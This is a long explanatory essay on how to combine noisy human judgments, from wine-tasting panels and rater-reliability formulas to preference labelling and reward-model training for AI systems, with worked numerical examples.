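An olive oil panel reaches a consistent verdict partly by training its tasters and partly by taking the median of at least eight scores. Pooling scores helps even when the judges are untrained, because random errors partly cancel out.

Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula for this effect in 1910. Say that every set of scores has a variance of 1 and that any two sets correlate at r. The variance of an average of k scores is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

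(k + k(k − 1)r) / k² = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Now take a second group of k scores of the same kind. Each score in one group has a covariance of r with each score in the other, so the two averages also have a covariance of r. Dividing this by the variance gives the correlation between the averages:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For six scores that correlate at 0.50, that is 3/3.5, or 0.86.

Two tasters usually agree with each other less than one taster agrees with herself, but the formula treats all scores as interchangeable and so assumes the two levels of agreement are equal. When the same six people taste again, their individual preferences affect both averages and make them more alike. With Ashton's average figures for wine, a reliability of 0.50 and a consensus of 0.34, we should expect the two averages to correlate at about 0.81 if the same six people taste again and 0.76 if six new people do.

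In *Evaluation of Wine Quality Using a Small-Panel Hedonic Scaling Method*, Lawless and colleagues (1997) had four small panels score 14 American Sauvignon Blancs by how much they liked them. The three panels of experienced judges agreed well with each other but less well with the fourth panel, wine drinkers with no special training, perhaps partly because that panel's scores were less reliable.

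The formula predicts whether a different panel would give the same verdict only if r is the consensus between judges. With Ashton's value of 0.34 for r, it gives these figures.

| Judges | Correlation with another panel of the same size | Correlation with what the judges share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 37 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The last column is the square root of the one before it. A panel of four, as at the California State Fair, does much better than a single judge, but reaching 0.90 takes 18 judges, and reaching 0.95 takes about twice that many.

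### More judges or more glasses

An organiser collecting ten scores for a wine could ask ten judges once or one judge ten times. The better choice depends on how much of the disagreement between judges comes from personal taste. One wine study measured how well judges agreed with themselves (reliability, 0.73) and with each other (consensus, 0.41), which is enough to split the variance of a score into parts.

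1. Two judges' scores have only shared taste in common, so shared taste makes up 41% of the variance.
2. Two scores from one judge have shared taste and that judge's private taste in common. Together these make up 73%, which leaves 32% for private taste.
3. The other 27% is occasion noise.

This assumes that the parts are independent and add up, that all judges are equally noisy, and that no judge remembers the first glass. Any shared bias counts as shared taste here, because it also makes judges agree.

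If m judges each taste the wine n times, shared taste keeps its full variance in their average, private taste shrinks with the number of judges, and noise shrinks with the total number of glasses. The average then correlates with shared taste at

√(0.41 / (0.41 + 0.32/m + 0.27/(mn)))

A judge who tastes the same wine many times can average out her noise but not her private taste, so she can reach at most √(0.41/0.73), or 0.75. Two judges who each taste it once do slightly better, at 0.76, and five reach 0.88.

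| How to spend ten glasses | Correlation with shared taste |
|---|---|
| One judge, ten times | 0.74 |
| Two judges, five times each | 0.83 |
| Five judges, twice each | 0.90 |
| Ten judges, once each | 0.93 |

Adding judges has less advantage over repeating one judge's ratings when noise is the main problem. Ashton's averages for wine give 0.82 for one judge rating each wine an unlimited number of times, and 0.85 for five judges rating each wine once. But those averages come from different studies, so they may not describe any real group of judges.

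A developer who wants to know what readers in general like should therefore spend most of the budget on new readers and a little on repeating some questions to the same readers, to separate private taste from noise.

### Adding scores, adding ranks

Most wine competitions add or average the judges' scores, which gives more influence to judges who spread their scores widely. Here is an invented panel of three judges.

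| Judge | Wine A | Wine B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94 | 84 |
| Second | 87 | 89 |
| Third | 88 | 90 |
| Sum | 269 | 263 |

Wine A wins by six points, although two of the three judges prefer B. If the first judge always leaves large gaps between wines, the result is due to her habit. Replacing scores with ranks would prevent this and give B the win. But she might have marked B down for a serious fault that the others missed, and ranks would lose that information. A compromise is to divide each judge's scores by their standard deviation, as De Nicolò and Dubois did, which removes the effect of the habit but keeps the relative size of each judge's gaps.

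The Plackett–Luce model also uses only the order of the wines, but it estimates a strength for each wine instead of adding up ranks. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the judge picks a favourite from all the wines, then a favourite from those that remain, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a wine is its strength divided by the total strength of the wines not yet picked. If wines A, B and C have strengths of 5, 3 and 2, the chance of the order A, B, C is 5/10 × 3/5, or 30%. The reverse order has a chance of 2/10 × 3/8, or 7.5%. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make all the judges' rankings most probable.

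With only two wines, the chance that a beats b is v_a/(v_a + v_b), where v_a and v_b are the wines' strengths. If we define a wine's score r as the logarithm of its strength, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. So a developer who asks people to rank five poems instead of comparing two can fit the same kind of scores.

The choice of method for combining judges' opinions can change the winner. At a blind tasting in Paris in 1976, nine judges scored ten white wines out of 20. A Californian Chardonnay, Chateau Montelena, got the highest total, and a French wine, the Meursault Charmes, came second. The Plackett–Luce model puts the Meursault first.

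Of the white wines, the judges agreed most about the Meursault and disagreed second most about the Montelena. This matters in the model because a wine that a judge ranks eighth has lost seven choices in a row, while a wine ranked second has lost only one. A few low placings can therefore hurt a wine more than several first places help it.

The reversal doesn't show that the Meursault was the better wine. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.43 for the Paris whites. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.36 between two judges' rankings, very close to Ashton's average for wine scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a second panel of nine would probably have ranked the wines similarly overall, with a correlation of about 0.84 between the two panels' rankings.

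The order of two wines next to each other on that list is less certain. If 60% of all qualified judges preferred Montelena to the Meursault, about 27% of nine-judge panels would still favor the Meursault by majority vote. No method of combining the nine opinions can correct for the small number of judges.

### Giving better judges more weight

The two organisers of the Paris tasting also scored the wines, although they never meant their scores to count. Their scores agreed least with everyone else's. Many panels must include judges who disagree with the rest in this way but whose scores do count, and giving those judges less weight might improve the combined score.

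If we know how noisy each judge is, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variance of each judge's errors. Take one judge with an error variance of 4 and another with 16. Their weights should be 0.8 and 0.2, which gives the weighted average an error variance of 3.2. A plain average has a variance of 5, which is worse than using the better judge alone. But if the organiser swaps the weights by mistake, the variance rises to 10.4.

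Organisers run that risk because they have to estimate the variances. *Decoding Information from noisy, redundant, and intentionally-distorted sources* describes a way to do this without an answer key. The method first estimates each item's quality from the ratings, then measures how far each rater's scores are from those estimates. Raters whose scores are further away get less weight, the new weights give better estimates of quality, and the procedure repeats. With only a few judges this can go wrong, because a judge who gains weight pulls the estimates towards her own scores, so she looks more accurate in the next round and gains still more weight.

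The Dawid–Skene model, from 1979, does a similar job for verdicts that fall into categories. In a simple version, each judge has one unknown chance, p, of giving the right answer. Imagine three readers who say whether the endings of many stories feel earned. The first and second agree on 74% of the stories, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Two readers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this means that

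2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The left-hand side is 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the three pairs. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so the first reader is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second reader and 70% for the third, assuming all three do better than chance.

When there are more readers and some answers are missing, a computer alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating the readers' error rates. Each vote gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the reader's chance of being right. The weights for these three readers are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. When the two weaker readers both contradict the best one, their combined weight of 2.24 narrowly exceeds 2.20, and they have about a 51% chance of being right if earned and unearned endings are equally common.

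Here, the "right" answer is only the one that best explains why the readers agree. A reader with consistent but unusual taste therefore looks the same as a careless one.

In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) measured how well each of 54 judges' scores correlated with the other judges' scores for 2,811 wines in a commercial competition. Most judges correlated strongly and positively with the others, but about a tenth gave scores that he couldn't distinguish from random ones. Some may have been guessing, and others may have had consistent preferences that nobody else on the panel shared. Blind replicates, in which judges unknowingly score the same wine more than once, would distinguish the two groups.

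Removing the random judges would help only a little. Suppose nine judges correlate with each other at 0.34 and a tenth writes down random numbers with the same spread. Removing the tenth judge raises the panel's correlation with shared taste from 0.89 to 0.91. Removing a judge with unusual but consistent taste brings a similar gain, but the organiser loses the only person who could have said that some drinkers would like the wine.

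*Finding the Wise and the Wisdom in a Crowd* (Carayol and Jackson, 2024) estimates the quality of the items together with each reviewer's accuracy and tendency to rate too high or too low. According to the wine blog Wine Gourd (2024), the paper re-evaluates the Paris tasting and assesses 19 named experts on young Bordeaux wines. Its method should be fairer than a plain average when some reviewers are harsh and each reviews different wines. But the paper defines a reviewer's bias relative to other people's tastes, so a bias that everyone shares doesn't count.

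### Errors that judges have in common

Shared bias survives these methods and can also make them favour the wrong judges. Suppose the first of three readers judges endings correctly 90% of the time. The other two are biased towards sad endings and are each right only 75% of the time. Because they tend to make the same mistakes, they agree with each other on 90% of the stories, while each agrees with the first reader on only 70%. The calculation above then estimates the first reader's accuracy at 72% and that of the other two at 95%, so the best reader gets the least weight.

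Plain averages don't reverse the order of the judges like this, but a bias the judges share limits their accuracy. In the wine study with a consensus of 0.41, suppose 10 of the 41 percentage points come from a bias that affects the whole panel, such as the order of the glasses. The average of five judges then correlates with real shared taste at 0.77 instead of 0.88, and adding judges can't raise the correlation above √(0.31/0.41), or 0.87. Two large panels that taste in the same order will still agree with each other almost perfectly.

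Judges can also create a shared error by talking. If a respected chairman praises a wine before the others have written anything down, his occasion noise becomes part of everyone's score. Discussion can also improve a verdict, as when one judge points out a fault that the rest missed. Judges who write down their scores before talking, as those at the State Fair did, preserve their independent scores and can still learn from the discussion.

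People who rate things online often see earlier ratings first. 1WineDude's *More Proof That Social Influence Is Eroding The Power Of Traditional Wine Reviews* reports on a study of a wine networking site by researchers from Seton Hall, Oxford and Exeter. The study found that other people's opinions influence supposedly private ratings. Because of this influence, a thousand such ratings may contain little more information than the first few dozen.

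### Amateurs and critics on Bordeaux

The average rating from a large crowd should contain very little noise, so we can see what else separates crowds from experts. *Crowdsourcing the assessment of wine quality* (Kopsacheilis, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) matched about 39,000 ratings from Vivino, an app for amateur wine drinkers, with the scores of six critics and two wine publications. The ratings covered 371 red Bordeaux wines, with a median of 73 amateur ratings per wine.

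The amateurs' averages correlated with the critics' scores at 0.40 on average. The critics correlated with each other at about 0.57.

The amateurs and critics must have been rating something different, because noise among the amateurs can't explain this gap. Even if two amateurs' ratings correlated at only 0.1, the average of 73 amateurs' ratings would have a reliability of 0.89. That average should correlate with a typical critic's scores at about 0.7 if the two groups had the same shared taste.

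Kopsacheilis and colleagues think the wine's age explains part of the difference. Red Bordeaux can be harsh when it is young. The critics tasted it from the barrel at six to eight months and tried to judge what it would become, while the amateurs rated what was in their glass, typically seven years after the harvest. For all 13 vintages in the data, amateurs gave higher ratings to bottles they opened later. In a separate analysis the researchers cite, critics who returned to a wine in later years didn't raise their scores on average, so critics seem to allow for ageing from the start. Kopsacheilis and colleagues would trust the app to choose a wine for tonight's dinner and the critics to choose one to keep as an investment.

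They also compared the ratings with the weather, which isn't a matter of opinion. A warm growing season and a dry August are good for Bordeaux grapes, and both amateurs and critics gave higher ratings to wines from such years. An extra degree between April and August was associated with a rise of 0.63 standard deviations in the amateurs' ratings and 0.83 in the critics'. Few taste domains offer such an outside check. It isn't quite independent, though, because the year is on the label and wine lovers know which vintages, such as 2005, have a good reputation. Some people may have rated that reputation along with the wine. A blind tasting of several vintages would show how much of the effect remains when tasters don't know the year.

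### Averages that nobody holds

The average of a group's ratings can be very reliable even when its members agree only weakly. When Leder and colleagues had students rate abstract paintings, the ratings of any two women correlated at only about 0.2 on average, yet Cronbach's alpha for the group was 0.92. The Spearman–Brown formula also gives 0.92 for 47 raters, roughly the size of each group. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports that, for a varied set of photographs, the average beauty ratings of two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.98, but a typical participant's ratings correlated with other people's at about 0.4.

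In the worst case, averaging scores produces a ranking that no judge agrees with. Say half of a panel gives a powerful wine 96 points and a delicate one 80, and the other half does the reverse. Both wines average 88, so a third wine that everyone gives 89 wins, even though every judge much prefers one of the other two. Ten times as many judges, split the same way, would pick the same winner.

In Leder's data, where women rated paintings by personal taste, shared taste accounted for 16% of the variance in ratings, private taste for 47% and noise for 23%. Most of the remainder came from some women rating everything higher than others did. From these components we can calculate how well different kinds of information would predict one woman's settled preferences among the paintings.

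| What we know | Paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| The group's shared taste, without any error | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| One earlier rating of each picture by the woman herself | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Both together | 0.87 | 0.92 |

For paintings, asking a judge for one rating tells you far more about her taste than knowing everything about the group's taste, and combining the two is barely better than using her rating alone.

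Other people's ratings are more useful to someone who hasn't seen the painting yet and has no rating of her own. *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste* (Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2018) models when other people's judgments help someone predict their own enjoyment. The gain depends on how similar the crowd's preferences are to the person's own, how diverse the crowd is, and how finely people discriminate between the items. A woman whose taste in faces is close to everyone else's can rely on strangers' judgments of faces, but for abstract paintings she would do better to find a few people who share her taste.

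When the aim is to please one person, the right approach is to ask that person the same question several times, even though repetition was a poor way to learn about shared taste. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, listeners' two ratings of the same voice recordings correlated at 0.49 on average, and private taste made up between 59% and 75% of the stable variation, depending on the style of singing or speaking. If errors are independent, the average of four ratings from one listener would have a reliability of 0.79. An average of one rating from each of four listeners would mostly reflect the taste they share, and listeners don't share much taste in voices.

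## How stable and how shared the preferences behind AI training are

Hodgson could measure how often wine judges contradict themselves because the State Fair served them the same wine three times. Developers rarely test the people who label their training data this way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that hardly anyone rates the same response twice in the most widely used preference datasets, so they searched two other datasets for the closest thing to a repeated rating.

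### Similar prompts, different scores

In PRISM, the first dataset, people from many countries scored chatbots' responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, the second, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to turn each request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings got similar lists. They looked for pairs that the same person had scored and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores.

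| Dataset | Pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median person's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) | 37% |

The two PRISM rates are hard to reconcile. A check in the paper's appendix covered 43,933 pairs at the same threshold, and 55% of them were inconsistent. The higher rate fits better with the average gap of 23.7 points, because if 80% of the gaps were below 15 points, the rest would have to average at least about 59.

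Neither rate measures occasion noise, because similar requests can get different responses. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the responses differed, and the person may have scored them differently because one was better.

The PluriHarms pairs have a similar problem. They come from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of these the researchers thought one request was more harmful than the other. In the three pairs they considered equivalent, people's scores for the two requests differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%.

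Only some of these shifts cancel out across people. Two requests about finding weaknesses in software got average scores of 48 and 49, although 22% of people scored them more than 30 points apart. Two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls got averages of 80 and 65, and one person scored them 100 and 0. If the reactor requests are equivalent, the wording produced a shared bias of 15 points, which adding raters wouldn't remove.

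Ghafouri and colleagues also tested the effect of dropping the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters. They repeatedly drew panels of five and took a majority vote on whether each request was harmful. Dropping these raters changed the verdict for 18.6% of requests.

That figure depends on a loose definition of inconsistency. The researchers measured how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of the same person's scores. Someone who gives a cruel request 95 and a mild one on the same theme 40 looks inconsistent, but may just have noticed the difference between them. In the appendix's separate counts, panels from the steadier half reversed 17 verdicts and panels from the less steady half reversed 11, so some verdicts seem to change whichever half a developer keeps.

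The steadier raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, which the researchers take as a sign that inconsistency makes people more lenient. But giving high scores could also make raters look more consistent. A person who finds everything in a theme extremely harmful will give scores close to 100, with little room to vary, much as the floor of 80 could make a harsh wine judge look consistent. The paper leaves open whether dropping inconsistent raters produces a better model.

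### When there is no preference to report

Someone who changes a score may never have had a firm opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases from PRISM into four categories. In each case, a person had given identical responses from the same model scores at least 15 points apart.

| Category | What produces the score | How to detect it | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | Ask again later and look for large swings on content that gives no reason for them | 25 |
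| Constructed preference | The person forms a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind | Change the wording but keep the meaning | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the response or misunderstood the task | Look for scores that make no sense, such as a high score for an obvious failure | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view | Check that it survives time and rewording, and fits the person's related views and choices | 1 |

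The idea of a non-attitude comes from Converse's 1964 research on public opinion, which found that people's answers on some political issues correlated so weakly over time that many seemed to have no opinion. In PRISM, one person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

A constructed preference has some basis. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Similarly, a reader might choose the more moving of two poems one day and the cleverer one the next.

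The researchers looked only at inconsistent scores, so finding a single genuine preference doesn't mean that such preferences are rare. They also separated non-attitudes from constructed preferences by their own view of whether anyone could care about the content. On that basis, they classed all 18 inconsistent scores for greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes. The scores alone couldn't have distinguished these 18 from constructed preferences.

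The distinction between a weak preference and no preference matters for training. If a reader picks the moving poem in 75% of varied situations, she has a weak preference, and the Bradley–Terry model can represent it as a small gap between the poems' scores. If she has no preference, there is nothing to learn from her choices.

Another experiment suggests that labellers are often only weakly aware of what they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and explain each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected response as the one they had chosen. People didn't object in 91% of these trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response.

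This is good evidence against relying on labellers' explanations, but weaker evidence that their choices were arbitrary. The page showed only one response, so people who trusted the page and had forgotten the details had little reason to object. Some explanations even described the response the person had actually chosen. Researchers would have to ask people to choose again to find out whether their choices would change.

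### The few true retests

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Each comparison showed two answers to a question the person had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on stored facts about the person.

| First verdict | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
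| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

If a person picks their usual favourite with probability p each time, they will make the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. About one choice in five would then go against the person's usual preference. The true share is probably a little lower, because answering "about the same" the second time also counted as a failure to repeat the choice.

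One would expect people to repeat strong preferences more often than slight ones, but this study is too small to show whether they do. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six. The researchers still dropped the slight preferences and trained and tested their reward model on 291 "much better" verdicts. That probably made the labels more reliable, but it also removed the close comparisons that a model could learn the difference between good and excellent from.

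People's preferences between two answers are only partly a matter of taste. Few studies have retested people's judgments of AI-made prose, images or music, and most of those are very small or measure something else.

The longest interval between ratings is in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026). A representative of a disability organisation rated AI images on a five-point scale for how well they portrayed the community, then rerated some of them six months later. Weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54, and most changes were by a single point. The researchers think the rater had become more discerning, since several images lost points for faults the rater had missed the first time. But the distribution of ratings hardly changed, so a stricter standard can't explain all the changes.

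In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), three people gave the same label to eight of nine repeated items. This is weak evidence of consistency, because people who repeat their labels only 70% of the time would still match on at least eight of nine items about one time in five.

People also seemed consistent when repeating their ratings in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. But they were rating how similar two texts were, not how good they were. One point is also a generous margin, since two different people's ratings of overall similarity were within one point of each other in 78% of comparisons.

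*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) recommends that each listener rate several pieces and that several listeners rate each piece. It rightly warns that low agreement may reflect different preferences. But unless some listeners rate the same piece twice, this design can't separate private taste from occasion noise, which is the variation in one listener's ratings of the same piece at different times.

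Repeating items to measure consistency would not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget and are enough to estimate the average consistency of a whole dataset to within about four percentage points.

Individual labellers are harder to judge. With 20 repeated comparisons each, one who chooses at random will still match at least 14 of their earlier choices about 6% of the time, while one who repeats 70% of their choices on average will match fewer than 14 about 39% of the time. Screening by background doesn't seem to help, because age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency between PluriHarms raters.

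### One score for two groups of readers

Even perfectly consistent readers can disagree. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, fitted a separate model to each of 101 readers of short fiction, using 17 measurable features such as sentence length and changes of mood. The readers fell into two clusters. The first, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and sentence structure, while the second, mostly experts, gave more weight to themes, rhythm and emotional shifts. (Part of the division may come from the stories, because the data combined five studies, each with its own stories and its own kind of reader.)

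A standard reward model gives each story one score for all readers, even when their tastes differ. Suppose 60% of readers care most about plot and 40% about style, and all of them compare the same three stories. The plot readers always rank the heist story first, the ghost story second and the prose poem third. The style readers always rank the ghost story first, the prose poem second and the heist story third.

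| Story | Beats the heist story | Beats the ghost story | Beats the prose poem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heist story | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Ghost story | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Prose poem | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks items by their average chance of beating the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model produces the same ranking when the data doesn't identify the groups. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any item any score.

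In this example, the fitted scores are 1.55 for the ghost story, 1.24 for the heist story and 0 for the prose poem. The model predicts that the ghost story will beat the heist story 58% of the time, but 60% of readers prefer the heist story, and more comparisons from the same readers wouldn't correct the error.

The ghost story may be a fair winner, since no reader ranks it last, but it wins only because the pool includes the prose poem, which no reader ranks first. Without the prose poem, the heist story beats it 60 to 40. The developer's choice of stories to compare can therefore determine which kind of story the model learns to write.

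The way votes are merged also affects which story comes first. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes the common practice of taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. With this method, the heist story wins both its comparisons and comes first, so two routine ways of combining the same choices produce different favourites.

Readers could also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. If the plot readers claimed to prefer the prose poem to the ghost story, the ghost story's average would fall to 40% and the heist story would win. Paid labellers have little reason to do this, but users might if their feedback shapes a model they rely on.

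A single ranking also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention grants for poorer students, while the poorer students badly need that information. The reward model learns to favor answers that leave it out. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover people's average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. Asking for ratings would capture strength of feeling but would also give more influence to people with extreme views.

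Random variation distorts a ranking less than differences between groups do. If the variation is independent and follows the same distribution for every item, the reward model generally ranks items by their average benefit.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

Instead of giving each response a single score, a reward model can predict a range of scores. In one of the versions that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The chance that a beats b is then

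Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Say an ordinary poem has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A poem with a mean of 1 and the same standard deviation should beat it 92% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2, the second poem should win only 69% of the time, because opinions about it are more divided.

This method needs only ordinary comparisons, with no record of who made them. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on data in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They measured the share of variation in predicted scores that came from differences between responses rather than from the spread around each response's mean. The share was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two together, so the model detected the mixture without any information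 about it.

The spread can also help identify harmful responses. The researchers tested another version of the model on trick prompts, each with a safe and a harmful response. When they ranked responses by mean score, the harmful one ranked higher 32% of the time. When they used the bottom 1% of each predicted range instead, this fell to 13%, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. For poems, such caution could be a mistake, because it would favour work that nobody dislikes over work that some readers love.

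A developer can't tell from a wide range, any more than from a win rate, whether readers disagree with each other or keep changing their minds. If the readers fall into two groups with stable but different tastes, the developer might offer each group different poems. To find those groups, the developer needs to know which reader gave each verdict and have readers repeat some of their judgments.

### A model for each reader

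A personal reward model avoids compromise but has far less data to learn from. Marco's readers had often judged only a few stories, so Marco and colleagues turned each reader's scores into pairwise comparisons to get more training examples. The extra pairs contain no new opinions. If a reader scored one story too high by accident, the error affects every pair that includes that story.

The study of disability images suggests that one judge may need to provide around 300 ratings. It trained a separate model for each of three communities on ratings by that community's representative, who had first spent months consulting other members. Performance levelled off at about that number of ratings and was unreliable for the community that supplied fewer. The models agreed with the communities' ratings significantly better than standard image metrics did.

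*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reduces how much data each new person has to provide. Its method learns a small set of reward functions from many people, then describes each person by the weight they give each one. If one function measures plot and another measures style, a reader who cares mostly about plot might have weights of 0.8 and 0.1. The developer has to estimate only these few weights for a new reader.

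The researchers tested this on simulated users, played by language models, with 100 preferences each. They also used PRISM, but had to add synthetic preferences to it. Their method learned more from each answer when users compared the pairs it could predict least confidently than when they compared random pairs. Choosing pairs this way might work less well with real readers, who may waver over the same pairs.

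A chatbot that knows a person's background doesn't always give answers they like. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the answer that used facts about them in 39% of comparisons and the answer that didn't in 42%. When the developers told the chatbots to use such facts wherever possible, these figures were 35% and 49%. A reward model with access to these facts, trained on people's choices, predicted 73% of their strong preferences, compared with 60% for a language model without such training.

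Inconsistent choices are a bigger problem for a personal model than for a pooled one. In a pooled model, one reader's random choices partly cancel out against everyone else's, but a personal model is trained on one reader alone and can treat a run of chance choices as a preference.

Suppose a reader decides 20 comparisons between stories by tossing a coin, and a model checks her choices against 17 unrelated features, each stronger in one story of every pair. There is about a 50% chance that at least one feature will seem to attract or repel her in 15 or more of the 20 choices. The model might then predict that she prefers long sentences, and a writing assistant trained on its scores would give her more of them.

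Splitting the variance in scores into shared taste, private taste and noise shows when personalising is worthwhile. In Ashton's averages for wine, private taste makes up 16% of the variance and noise 50%. Suppose a developer knows what judges in general think of a wine and wants to predict one judge's settled opinion of it. If the developer assumes she agrees with the general opinion, the error variance is 16% of the total variance. If the developer treats one score from her as her settled opinion, it is 50%, about three times as large. She would have to taste the wine four times before her average score predicted her settled opinion better than the general opinion does.

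For the abstract paintings in Leder's study, private taste accounted for 47% of the variance and noise for 23%, so a single rating already halves the error. A developer who knows these shares can also give each rating partial weight. The best weight for a single rating is the private-taste variance divided by the sum of the private-taste and noise variances. This is about 0.67 for the paintings and 0.24 for wine. Even with the best weight, one rating from the wine judge reduces the error only from 0.16 to 0.12.

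## Learning from labels with random errors

A model of one reader's taste can learn a run of chance choices as a preference, but this becomes less likely with more labels. Random, independent errors slow a reward model's learning but don't limit how good it can eventually become.

Suppose each pair of poems has a right answer, the poem that readers would choose more often if the developer asked many times. Each label names the other poem with probability e, the flip rate. Two independent labels for a pair then agree with probability a, where

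a = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e + 2e²

which rearranges to

(1 − 2e)² = 2a − 1

This is the Dawid–Skene calculation with the same accuracy for every label. If two labels agree on 70% of pairs, (1 − 2e)² is 0.40 and the error rate e is about 0.18. This rate includes only occasion noise if both labels come from the same reader, but also private taste if they come from different readers.

The same quantity determines how many more labels the developer needs because of the errors. Suppose the developer wants to know whether readers favour poems that rhyme. With an 18% flip rate, a real preference looks only 1 − 2e, or 0.63, times as strong as it is, while the chance differences between poems are as large as before. Chance differences in an average shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so making up for the weaker signal takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, or 2.5 times here.

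| Flip rate | Two labels agree | Labels needed, relative to error-free ones | Perfect model's score against single labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 1.2 times | 95% |
| 10% | 82% | 1.6 times | 90% |
| 18% | 70% | 2.5 times | 82% |
| 30% | 58% | 6.3 times | 70% |
| 40% | 52% | 25 times | 60% |

At a flip rate of 40%, two labels agree hardly more often than two coin tosses, yet enough data would still reveal the preference. Only at 50% do the labels contain no information. (A bias that all readers share isn't a flip in this sense, because it changes which poem they choose more often.)

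### Why a perfect model scores 82%

Developers usually test a reward model on labels as noisy as its training labels. A perfect model matches a label whenever the label is right, so its expected score, called the noise ceiling, is 1 − e, or 82% in the example. Two people agree less often, 70% of the time, because both can make mistakes.

A reward model that matches people's labels 70% of the time is about as accurate as one reader, and it can still improve. If each label is wrong with probability e, and a model picks the right poem in a share q of pairs, its expected score is q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e. When e is 18%, a score of 75% means that the model is right about 90% of the time. If the developer tests it against the majority of three labels per pair, the highest expected score rises from 82% to 91%.

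These figures assume that all pairs have the same flip rate. Suppose instead that readers always agree on 40% of the pairs and toss a coin for the other 60%. Two labels still agree 70% of the time, but now even a perfect model can't be expected to score above 70%. For any mixture of easy and hard pairs that gives 70% agreement, the ceiling is between 70% and 82%. A model that scores 72% could therefore have a lot left to learn, or it could have reached a 70% ceiling and scored two points above it by luck. To find out, the developer can collect ten or so labels for some of the pairs. The ceiling is near 82% if most pairs split about 8 to 2, and near 70% if many split evenly and the rest not at all.

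### The formula that beat the psychologists

Psychologists have found that a model fitted to a person's noisy judgments can be more accurate than the person. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic using only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. All the patients had a hospital diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, which Goldberg could use to check the ratings.

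For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that multiplied each of the 11 scores by a weight and added the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced the psychologist's own ratings, without using the diagnoses.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula fitted to a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
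| Formula fitted to that average | 0.33 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Best formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

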